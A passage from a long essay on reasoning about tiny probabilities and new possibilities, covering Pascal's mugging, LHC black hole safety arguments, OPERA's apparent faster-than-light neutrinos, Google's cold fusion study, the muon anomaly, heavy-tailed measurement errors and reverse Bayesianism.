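This is good advice for dealing with strangers, and it probably explains why most people would walk away. But it isn't a complete answer if utility is unbounded, because the harm from attracting more muggers is finite, and a tiny probability of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives would outweigh it. When critics raised this, Mowshowitz answered in part that a person's choice is also a choice for everyone who reasons as she does, including people on other worlds. He also accepted an abrupt change of prior much like Yudkowsky's, except that his begins as soon as someone makes the claim. The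 argument about incentives doesn't apply to the dark-energy equations, because nobody is trying to profit from them.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of dealing with such gambles has a serious drawback. Suppose a person can have one happy year for certain. She can exchange it for a prize that is larger by any factor she chooses, but the exchange multiplies her chance of winning by 0.999. She can keep making exchanges of this kind. After 20,000 of them, her chance of winning anything is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million.

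If she thinks each exchange is an improvement and that improvements add up, she must prefer the final gamble to the certain year, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. If at some point she refuses an exchange however large the new prize, she is timid. She can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Expected utility without a bound is reckless, while expected utility with a bound is timid because, near the limit, even a prize a trillion times larger adds almost nothing.

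A recent defence of firm disbelief, which philosophers often dismiss as dogmatism, treats it as a loophole in this result. The result takes the probabilities as given, but nobody is given the probability that a mugger's claim is true. A person can start with a prior that falls at least as fast as the claimed effect grows and assigns zero probability to infinite effects. She will still act on some long odds. For example, she may vote in a close election among N voters for a 1 in N chance of affecting N people. But she can reject the argument that a claim's probability can't be very small just because nobody can rule the claim out.

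Holden Karnofsky tried to base such a prior on experience. If we infer from past actions that an action's value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then an action worth 20 starts with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁸. But ordinary decisions provide little evidence about visitors from another universe, and a prior this steep would be far harder to overcome than the leverage penalty.

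The usual objection to firm disbelief is that it is wishful thinking, because it rejects claims based on what believing them would lead someone to do. Its defender replies that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, is no better founded. Someone who considers all sequences of coin tosses equally probable, like Lindley's scientist, learns nothing from 100 zeros in a row. To learn anything, she has to consider some sequences more probable beforehand, and her only reason for favouring the simple ones is that she could not function otherwise.

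The comparison is fair up to a point. Usefulness alone does not favor Occam's razor or firm disbelief over the many other assumptions that would also make learning possible. More importantly, evidence can outweigh a preference for simplicity, but it cannot raise a probability of zero. Beckstead has pointed out that some current theories in physics imply that our descendants could create infinitely many happy lives. Anyone who gives infinite effects a probability of zero has to reject those theories now and keep rejecting them whatever astronomers observe.

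## How physicists acted on results that known physics excludes, 2008 to 2025

Physicists sometimes have to decide what to do when the accepted theory might be wrong. In 2008 they had to decide whether to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, which could have destroyed the Earth if several well-supported theories were false. In 2011 a careful experiment, OPERA, detected neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light.

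### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that these collisions might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected such a black hole to vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. If Hawking was wrong, a black hole might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

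Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, thought there was a very strong case that such black holes would decay rapidly, but they worked out what would happen if they didn't. Their evidence came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report that CERN commissioned, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth, and about 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

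The comparison has a gap, which both papers acknowledge. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces moves fast and may pass straight through the Earth. Two beams that meet head-on can produce something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. Giddings and Mangano argued that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the Earth even at high speed, so if such black holes were dangerous, the Earth would already have been destroyed. Neutral ones might escape, so for those they turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole.

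How quickly a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger than usual. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to do any noticeable damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls in at least one of them.

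### The chance that the argument is flawed

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought that such reports answer a slightly different question from the one that matters. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it, a report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

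P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's probability of disaster, making it about a thousand times the report's. For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, and might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent.

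A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in the top journals get. Physicists have made serious mistakes even when they knew lives were at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

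The safety arguments for colliders have had flaws too. An earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often such disasters happen. They argued instead from how late the Earth formed, since most observers would live on planets that formed earlier if disasters were frequent. But Adrian Kent showed in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this reasoning fails for any disaster that can destroy a planet only after it has formed.

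Tegmark and Bostrom then revised the paper to rely mainly on other planets and stars, whose destruction we would have survived to notice. They kept the argument from the Earth's age for disasters that spread at the speed of light. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The revision did not remove Kent's second objection. Tegmark and Bostrom had assumed that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, but on the most cautious assumptions the factor is only 10, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion per year.

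For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. A disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula must be below about 1 in 7 million. The table assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, which they considered generous.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths |
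|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 0.15% | 1 in 7 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |

So everything depends on the first column. Ord and colleagues thought we have very little idea what value to put there, and that going below 0.15 percent without a substantive argument would be overly bold.

### Can anyone bound the second term?

Giddings and Mangano's paper supplies some of that argument. Suppose A stands only for the claim that black holes decay. If that claim is false, the existence of white dwarfs is still evidence of safety. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that black holes are stable, a 1 in 10 chance that stable ones would be neutral, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the white dwarf argument fails. If each of these figures assumes the earlier failures, we can multiply them to get one in 10 million, or 650 expected deaths. The LHC also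 has to be able to make black holes. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths falls to 6.5.

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why layers of argument help. Ord and colleagues agreed that the combination was much stronger than any of its parts, but replied that A should stand for the whole safety case, white dwarfs included, which again raises the question of what happens if A is false. Any new bound is one more argument that might be wrong, and the same mistake may affect several layers. Even the two safety papers of 2008 are not independent, since Mangano was an author of both and the CERN review takes its analysis of black holes from the other paper.

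Still, some layers depend less than others on the theory in doubt. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a blog post that made the same point before the paper did, observes that physicists in the 1880s would have calculated a zero probability that an experiment could curve space and time. They would have been wrong about gravity, but they could still have counted stars. The white dwarf argument needs some theory to work out how black holes slow down and grow, but the growth that matters happens over distances at which physicists have thoroughly tested the laws of motion. The stars are also far enough away that we would still be here to notice if they had disappeared.

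Some participants claimed more than this. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about the legal side of the dispute, one of CERN's committees called the safety review "proof". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁶, and nobody can know that. The 2017 article makes the opposite mistake when it suggests that the ceiling on the risk is roughly the chance of an error in the safety report, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The risk would be that high only if disaster were certain whenever the report was wrong. By that standard, hardly any new experiment would be safe enough to run.

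Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. They replied that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. Yudkowsky rejected this balancing argument in the case of the mugger because the two probabilities would have to match exactly. It works better as a practical rule to examine dangers for which somebody can at least describe a mechanism. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the reader's probability of disaster is about one in 10 million.

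CERN started the LHC in September 2008. We can learn little from the Earth's survival about whether the decision was right, partly because nearly everyone expected the Earth to survive and partly because nobody would be left to record its destruction.

### Neutrinos that arrived 60 nanoseconds early

Neutrinos are very light particles that interact so weakly with matter that a beam of them can pass through hundreds of kilometres of rock. From 2009 to 2011, the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos travelling about 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would need 2.4 milliseconds for the trip. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres.

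The team gave a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds from possible faults in clocks, cables and distances. Combined as the square root of the sum of squares, the two errors come to 10.1 nanoseconds, which put the result 6.0 standard deviations (six sigma) from the speed of light. If errors follow the bell curve, chance produces a deviation at least that large about once in 500 million measurements. The team had timed more than 16,000 neutrinos with atomic clocks and measured the distance they travelled to within 20 centimetres.

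An earlier observation was strong evidence against OPERA's result. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and detectors on Earth caught some of its neutrinos. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million, as OPERA's seemed to, they would have arrived four years before the light. They arrived within hours of it, which limits any difference in speed to two parts in a billion. Adam and colleagues cited this limit in their own paper. The evidence was not conclusive, because the neutrinos from the star had less than a thousandth of the energy of those from CERN, and the extra speed might depend on energy.

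A few days after the announcement, Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, closed much of that gap. They calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and positrons, so the beam should have lost most of its high-energy neutrinos on the way. However, Evslin (2011), in *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models*, discusses models that could avoid this energy loss. In these models, neutrinos and electrons have the same top speed, which exceeds the speed of light only inside dense matter. Such a model could accommodate both a faster-than-light trip through rock and a normal one through empty space.

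The team posted the paper online, presented it at a seminar at CERN on 23 September, and asked other physicists to look for mistakes. They offered no explanation for the result. Their spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said in CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* that the potential impact was "too large to draw immediate conclusions or attempt physics interpretations". This was sensible for a team that doubted its result but couldn't find anything wrong with it. Publishing risked embarrassment, but it brought in suggestions and independent measurements that the team could not have produced alone.

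Most physicists seem to have expected the result to be a mistake. Jim Al-Khalili, of the University of Surrey, promised to eat his shorts on live television if the neutrinos had travelled faster than light. Chodos (2011) wrote in *Superluminal neutrinos?* that the result would probably be refuted despite its six-sigma significance. In the forum discussion *Particles break light-speed limit?*, one commenter offered odds of 99 to 1 against any information travelling faster than light.

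Those odds suggest that physicists doubted the reported significance. If the errors follow a bell curve, a six-sigma result has a likelihood ratio of up to e¹⁸, or about 66 million, in favour of a real effect. Someone who is still 99 percent sure there is no effect must have started with a probability of about one in 7 billion or lower that the effect was real, or else does not believe the likelihood ratio. The second is much more plausible. Like Jaynes with Mrs Stewart's cards, physicists gave a non-negligible probability to errors that nobody had listed.

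### The loose cable

In November 2011 the team repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long. The original bursts had lasted more than 10,000 nanoseconds, so the team could not tell when any single neutrino set out. About 20 neutrinos from the new pulses arrived just as early. This eliminated one possible error, but the repeat had used the same clocks and cables, and Al-Khalili told the Science Media Centre that he was "not yet ready to get out my knife and fork" because many other possible errors remained.

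The problem was in one of those cables, an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time from a satellite receiver on the surface to OPERA's main clock underground. The team had measured its delay in 2006 and 2007, and gave an uncertainty of one nanosecond. When they measured it again in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer. A connector was not properly plugged in, so less light reached the clock and the electronics took longer to respond. The clock therefore ran behind, and every neutrino seemed to arrive early.

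They also found that an oscillator in the main clock ran slightly fast, which had made the neutrinos seem later and so had hidden part of the first error. In a revised version of the paper, Adam and colleagues corrected both faults and found an early arrival of 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 7.4. Cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, showed that the two experiments' clocks had shifted apart around August 2008 and back again in December 2011, so the bad connection had been there for the entire measurement.

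Another experiment under the same mountain had meanwhile checked the speed with its own timing system. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports only seven neutrinos, which arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early with errors of 4.9 and 9.0. This small sample was more informative than the earlier 16,000 neutrinos because it was timed separately from the faulty clock. In May 2012 four experiments measured the speed again with short pulses, and all their results agreed with the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) now reports a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds, well within OPERA's errors.

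### Ten million dollars for cold fusion

Cold fusion is closer to the stranger's box, since it would have supplied a great deal of cheap energy. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, at the University of Utah, claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result reliably, and within months most physicists had dismissed the claim.

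Google later funded a new investigation of cold fusion, which cost about $10 million according to Pocketmags. Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) say in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* that they were motivated by the possibility that the dismissal had been premature. They did not start from a belief that the effect was real. Their concern was reasonable, because the early failures had made the subject disreputable and largely ended mainstream work on it. The later lack of good evidence therefore partly reflected a lack of good experiments.

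As a rough calculation, suppose a working method would be worth $10 trillion and the programme had a 1 in 10 chance of finding the effect if it existed. Spending $10 million would then break even if the probability that cold fusion is real were 1 in 100,000. The researchers also expected to learn something about how metals absorb hydrogen, whether or not they found the effect. If that knowledge were worth $9 million, the threshold would fall to 1 in 1 million. The knowledge also matters because, without it, the case for the programme gets stronger whenever somebody names a larger prize, which is the tactic the mugger uses.

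The Google-funded team, led by Curtis Berlinguette, built calorimeters, which measure heat very accurately, to look for heat that chemistry could not explain. Much of the interest was in palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. Earlier experiments at SRI International, a research institute in California, had found excess heat only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen. Berlinguette explained in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that this state is unstable and hard to maintain long enough to measure reliably. The programme found no evidence of cold fusion.

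Finding nothing should only slightly lower anyone's probability that the effect is real. On the figures above, the programme would have missed a real effect nine times in ten, so the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is 0.9, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 falls to about 1 in 111,000. The researchers wrote that continued scepticism was justified but that more work was needed before anyone could rule the effect out entirely. They were right about the scepticism, but wanting to rule the effect out is a weak reason to spend more money, because no experiment can rule anything out entirely. A way to keep the palladium stable would be a better reason, since a test that would probably detect a real effect is worth much more.

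The programme did produce by-products, and the team had published nine peer-reviewed papers by May 2019. Six years after the programme became public, Philip Ball wrote in The New World that a later paper in *Nature* had vindicated the team's view that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying for its own sake.

### A prediction that moved to meet the measurement

The muon anomaly lasted for more than twenty years, while OPERA's early neutrino arrival lasted only months, and the collider and cold fusion cases concerned effects that nobody had reliably seen. A muon resembles an electron but is about 200 times heavier, and it behaves like a tiny magnet. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts its magnetic strength to many decimal places. Unknown particles would change that strength slightly, so a mismatch between prediction and measurement might reveal them.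 *The Muon Magnetic Moment and Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) cites a 2001 article whose title called the muon's magnetism a harbinger of "new physics".

*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) gave the field's consensus prediction. An update with the same title (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) replaced that prediction. The table gives the part of the muon's magnetism that simple theory does not explain, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

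| | Value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Prediction of 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Average of measurements, 2025 | 116,592,072 | 15 |

The final measurement is 5.8 sigma from the 2020 prediction but only 0.6 sigma from the 2025 prediction. The measured value had hardly changed, while the prediction had moved by 223 units, more than five times its stated error.

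The difficult part of the prediction is the effect of quarks, which physicists cannot calculate by hand. In 2020 they inferred it from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. A newer experiment of this kind then gave a higher value than the older ones, as did large computer simulations of quarks. The 2025 prediction uses the simulations. Several groups had run such simulations separately, which lessens the suspicion that physicists adjusted the calculation to match a number they already knew. The disagreement among the collision experiments was still unexplained in 2025, which is one reason to hesitate to call the anomaly closed.

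In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, the Standard Model may be fine, but the argument used to derive the predicted number from it was flawed. Physicists had spent the intervening years measuring the muon more precisely and redoing the calculation, and each would have been worthwhile whether or not new particles existed.

### How often measurements miss

These cases do not show that anomalies always go away. They were chosen because they are famous and well documented, and four cases would be too few to establish a frequency even if they had been picked at random. Other anomalies proved to be real, including Lloyd's cone of light and the stones that fell at L'Aigle. The list of colliders that did not destroy the Earth is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record one that did.

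Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1986 that physicists who measured constants such as the speed of light had consistently underestimated their errors. In a much larger study, *Not Normal* (2016), Bailey used 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields to compare how far apart measurements of the same quantity were, relative to their stated errors. If errors follow the bell curve, disagreements of five sigma should occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found them up to 100,000 times as often, or about once in 17.

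The differences fitted curves with much heavier tails, often close to the Cauchy distribution, in which large misses are common. This changes how much evidence a reported significance provides. The table is for a six-sigma result like OPERA's and a prior probability of one in a billion. Its likelihood ratios compare an effect of exactly the reported size with no effect, so they favour an effect as strongly as possible. The middle row uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a curve between the other two.

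| Distribution of errors | Chance of missing by six sigma or more | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 in 500 million | 66 million | 1 in 16 |
| Student's t | 1 in 108 | 169 | 1 in 6 million |
| Cauchy | 1 in 10 | 37 | 1 in 27 million |

If errors follow the bell curve, physicists should have taken faster-than-light neutrinos quite seriously, but if they follow either of the other two distributions, physicists were right to go on looking for a loose cable. Which distribution fits a particular experiment depends on how carefully its team worked. Bailey thinks that uncertainties in physics improve quickly enough for the field's usual five-sigma standard to be practical. Even so, a significance level alone does not justify a likelihood ratio of millions.

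Heavy tails also affect which measurement to make next. If errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a single measurement needs to be about 1,000 sigma from the accepted value to have a likelihood ratio of a million. Four independent experiments that each find the same effect at six sigma have a combined ratio of 37⁴, or nearly 1.9 million. Adding a second clock is therefore usually more useful than reading the first more precisely, provided that the two do not share a source of error, such as a cable.

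## Changing one's beliefs when a new possibility comes to light, 2013 to 2026

The OPERA team had allowed for unknown errors from the start, and the loose connector they later found was one of these. Suppose Clara picks up the box in the shop, feels something heavy slide about inside, and concludes that it is either a battery or a spring, without allowing for anything else. An assistant then mentions that some of these boxes contain a flywheel.

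### Why conditioning cannot add a state

Suppose Clara had given the battery a probability of 75 percent and the spring 25 percent. She had no probability for the flywheel, so Bayes's rule has nothing to update. An observer who knows about flywheels could fill in a number for her, but it would have to be zero, because the battery and the spring already add up to 100 percent. Under Bayes's rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

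In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson break conditioning into two instructions. A person should become certain of what she has learned and leave every probability conditional on it unchanged. Clara has nothing to apply these instructions to, because "It might be a flywheel" does not imply that anything on her list is true or false.

### Keeping the old odds

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When someone adds new possibilities to their list, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. The rule is called "reverse" because ordinary learning removes possibilities from the list. If Clara gives the flywheel 20 percent, the battery and the spring share the other 80 percent at the old odds of 3 to 1.

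| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 75% | 60% |
| Spring | 25% | 20% |
| Flywheel | not considered | 20% |

Karni and Vierø, like Savage, derived probabilities from preferences. In their framework, a state specifies what every available action would lead to. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a student choosing between two graduate schools, each of which could lead to a research job or a teaching job, so there are four states. If she realizes that either school could also lead to a private-sector job, there are nine states, including the original four. If she instead discovers a third school, each original state splits in two, according to which of the two jobs that school would lead to.

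The main axioms, in words, are these.

- Before and after the discovery, the person maximizes expected utility with some set of probabilities.
- Her attitude to risk does not change. She ranks lotteries with known chances over familiar outcomes as she did before.
- If two acts differ only in the old states, she ranks them as she did before. If the old states have split, she ranks bets on the old events as she did before.

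The last axiom is the main reason the old probabilities keep their ratio. Before Clara hears about flywheels, she thinks the box has a 75 percent chance of holding a battery and a 25 percent chance of holding a spring. If dollars count as utilities, she is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if the box holds a battery and one that pays $3 if it holds a spring. Both bets pay nothing if it holds a flywheel, so by the axiom she must still be indifferent after hearing about flywheels. She must therefore still think the battery three times as probable as the spring.

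In some cases the rule is plainly right. Becker and colleagues describe an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles, to which somebody unexpectedly adds an unknown number of red ones. However many red marbles are added, black and white remain equally probable, because the urn still holds 50 of each.

The rule does not determine the 20 percent that Clara gave the flywheel. She could have given it 1 percent or 99 percent and still kept the odds at 3 to 1. If the assistant had mentioned free energy instead, she could not have used the rule to work out whether its probability was above 1 in 10,000, the threshold for paying $100. The 2013 theory also assumed that a discovery rules out none of the old possibilities, which is often untrue in science. Michelson and Morley, for instance, looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, and their results helped to discredit the ether. Karni,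 Vierø and a colleague later extended the theory to cases where a discovery does rule out old possibilities.

### Adding a state and splitting one

Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone wondering what the local cinema will show tonight. She has considered four possibilities: a French thriller, a French comedy, a German thriller and a German comedy. If she then realizes that the film could be a drama, she adds two more, a French drama and a German drama. If she instead realizes that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow, each of the original four splits in two.

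The difference matters because only an added state takes probability from the old ones. The philosopher Richard Bradley, who defended the rule in a 2017 book, used tomorrow's weather as an example. Someone who gives "cold and cloudy" 20 percent and then thinks of humidity should divide that 20 percent between humid and dry. But if she thinks of mist, which she regards as an alternative to cloud, rain, snow and sun, she has to reduce all the old probabilities by the same proportion.

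Whether a new possibility adds a state or splits an existing one can depend on how Clara described the old states. She could have sorted the contents into "battery" and "something mechanical", with a spring as the only mechanical thing she had thought of. The flywheel would then split "something mechanical", whereas it would add a third state to "battery" and "spring".

### Bob's flat and the lion on the coin

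The philosopher Anna Mahtani used this ambiguity to construct a counterexample in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021). You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a 50 percent chance each to Bob and the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 50 percent to "the singer is a tenant". Then you realize there may be another tenant.

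You had already considered both "Bob" and "a tenant", at odds of 1 to 1. If these odds must stay the same, "a tenant" can be no more probable than "Bob", so the other tenant has zero probability. The same problem arises if the rule applies only to possibilities that exclude each other. The landlord and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so each stays at 50 percent. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, so Bob must stay as probable as the landlord, at 50 percent, which leaves no probability for anyone else.

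The natural reaction is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and let "a tenant" become more probable. This suggests keeping the old odds only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, a repair Steele and Stefánsson had proposed in an early draft. The possibility that it is the other tenant excludes both Bob and the landlord, so the odds between those two stay the same. "A tenant" includes the new possibility, so its odds may change.

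Mahtani's other case has the same form. You are about to see the toss of a fair British ten pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 50 percent each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the coin lands showing Stonehenge, it shows neither heads nor the lion, so the repaired rule requires heads and the lion to stay equally probable.

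| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, sensible answer | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Coin, repaired rule | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Coin, sensible answer | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Under the repaired rule, you would give tails a probability of 60 percent because of a picture. Your earlier probabilities were the same in both cases, so no rule based only on them can give the right answer in both.

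Mahtani concludes that you must have had some attitude to the missing possibility before it entered your mind. In one version of the example, the singer shouts that he and Bob are both tenants and have rights. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have stayed there many times and nobody ever mentioned another tenant. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so something else must explain the difference. Mahtani suggests that you may already have had a probability for another tenant, in the sense that you were disposed to bet or react in certain ways.

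This explanation is persuasive for the flat, but the coin has a simpler one. You know that the coin is fair whatever is engraved on it, and you could know that without any disposition concerning Stonehenge. You need to know why heads has a probability of 50 percent to decide which probability to keep, and a list of probabilities does not include that reason. Mahtani also leaves open whether people have attitudes to possibilities that require radically new concepts. Clara would probably be astonished by a box that made energy from nothing, which suggests that she has some such attitude, but her astonishment is not enough to determine a probability.

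### When a new possibility is itself a clue

Steele and Stefánsson object to the rule for a different reason. They argue that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other, and then their odds should change. In one of their examples, a woman tells her partner that she will be working late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning his surprise party. He had not thought of this, and he now considers it much more likely that the woman and his best friend are just good friends.

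Suppose that before that evening he thought there was a 1 in 100 chance of an affair. He thought a secret visit had a 1 in 2 chance if they were having an affair and a 1 in 1,000 chance if they were not. After seeing the visit, his odds were therefore about 5 to 1 in favour of an affair. Once he thinks of parties, he raises the chance of a secret visit without an affair from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the odds become about 2 to 1 against. His odds changed because he thought of another innocent explanation for what he had already seen.

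The same thing can happen to a buyer who has watched a lamp run off the energy box for a week. She thought one fake in ten could pass that test. If she then hears that a transmitter behind the wall can power a lamp, she should raise that estimate and lower her odds that the box is real.

Splitting a state can also change the probabilities. The cinemagoer who realizes that the dialogue may be easy or hard may also think that the owner is simple-minded and probably chose something easy. If she associates easy dialogue with thrillers, she will now consider a thriller more likely than before. One could object that she already knew about the owner and was only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she could not have made the inference earlier, because it had not occurred to her that films differ in how easy their dialogue is.

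They then consider whether a weaker rule might survive, the obvious candidate being that her probabilities should stay the same on the supposition that the truth lies within the old list. When an old possibility is split, however, the old list still covers everything, so this rule would fix every old probability, and the cinema example counts against it too. They leave open whether the rule holds when states are added. More generally, they argue that conditioning can separate the beliefs that new evidence changes directly from those it leaves alone, because the possibilities stay fixed. When the possibilities change, any old belief may turn out to depend on the new one, so there is no general way to say which beliefs a cautious person should keep.

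Steele and Stefánsson still accept that the rule may be right in Karni and Vierø's own setting, and that the old odds should stay the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to them. But the person has to judge whether it is irrelevant, and the coin example shows that she cannot do so just by checking which possibilities exclude each other.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, moves that judgment to the beginning. A person first works out how the possibilities on her new list correspond to those on her old one, including which ones count as the same. She then assigns probabilities, keeping the old ratios between possibilities that carried over. In the flat example, she might carry over "Bob" and "the landlord" and treat "a tenant" as a broader category than before. In the coin example, she might carry over "heads" and "tails" and treat "lion" as narrower. The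 ratio rule then gives the sensible answer in both cases.

Roussos proposes making the correspondence conservatively, to preserve earlier reasoning that the discovery has not affected, and spells this out for a special case. This approach seems to describe what careful people do better than a single formula does, but most of the difficulty is now in the first stage, because someone who already knows which answer is sensible will find the correspondence that yields it.

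### Splitting "something else"

*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) rejects the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that ordinary Bayesian reasoning has failed and needs a supplement. Suppose you have never heard of short stories, and you wonder whether a wrapped book is a novel or poetry. If you assign a probability to "it is a novel or poetry", probability theory requires you to assign one to its negation too, so "something else" was already on your list. When you learn about short stories, you split "something else" into "short stories" and "something else still", just as you would split "poetry" on learning that some poems are in prose. On this view, becoming aware of a possibility always means drawing a distinction you could not draw before.

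De Canson argues, against the usual objection, that people can sometimes assign a probability to a catch-all without knowing what it contains. If someone who loves experimental writing gives you a book, you have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many theories have failed may be confident that the true one is still missing from the list. Named possibilities can be just as obscure, since someone with no training in physics may have no idea how to compare two theories of quantum gravity.

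These are good replies to the claim that a catch-all is uniquely defective. They also help Clara a little. Suppose she had given the battery 60 percent, the spring 20 percent and "something else" 20 percent. When she hears about flywheels, she might move 12 points from "something else" to them and keep 8 for anything still missing. The probabilities of the battery and the spring stay the same. Because the flywheel's share comes from the reserve, merely hearing of it cannot raise its probability above 20 percent, whereas reverse Bayesianism sets no limit.

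Clara still has to choose both the 20 and the 12. If the assistant had mentioned free energy, she should have bought the box only if free energy deserved more than 1/2,000 of her reserve. Someone might infer from the gift-giver's taste or the history of physics that the reserve should be large, but could not infer from either how to divide it that finely. De Canson neither offers nor claims to offer a method for this. The argument is about what a Bayesian model can represent.

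Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that Clara's "something else" is well defined, since she would need to grasp all possibilities to know what is left after removing the ones she has named. That seems too strict, because most people understand "it's not a battery or a spring" without grasping every possibility. They argue more convincingly that Clara, as described, never has the thought "something else", so a model that gives her that thought cannot represent her actual mistake.

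### Evidence that nobody foresaw

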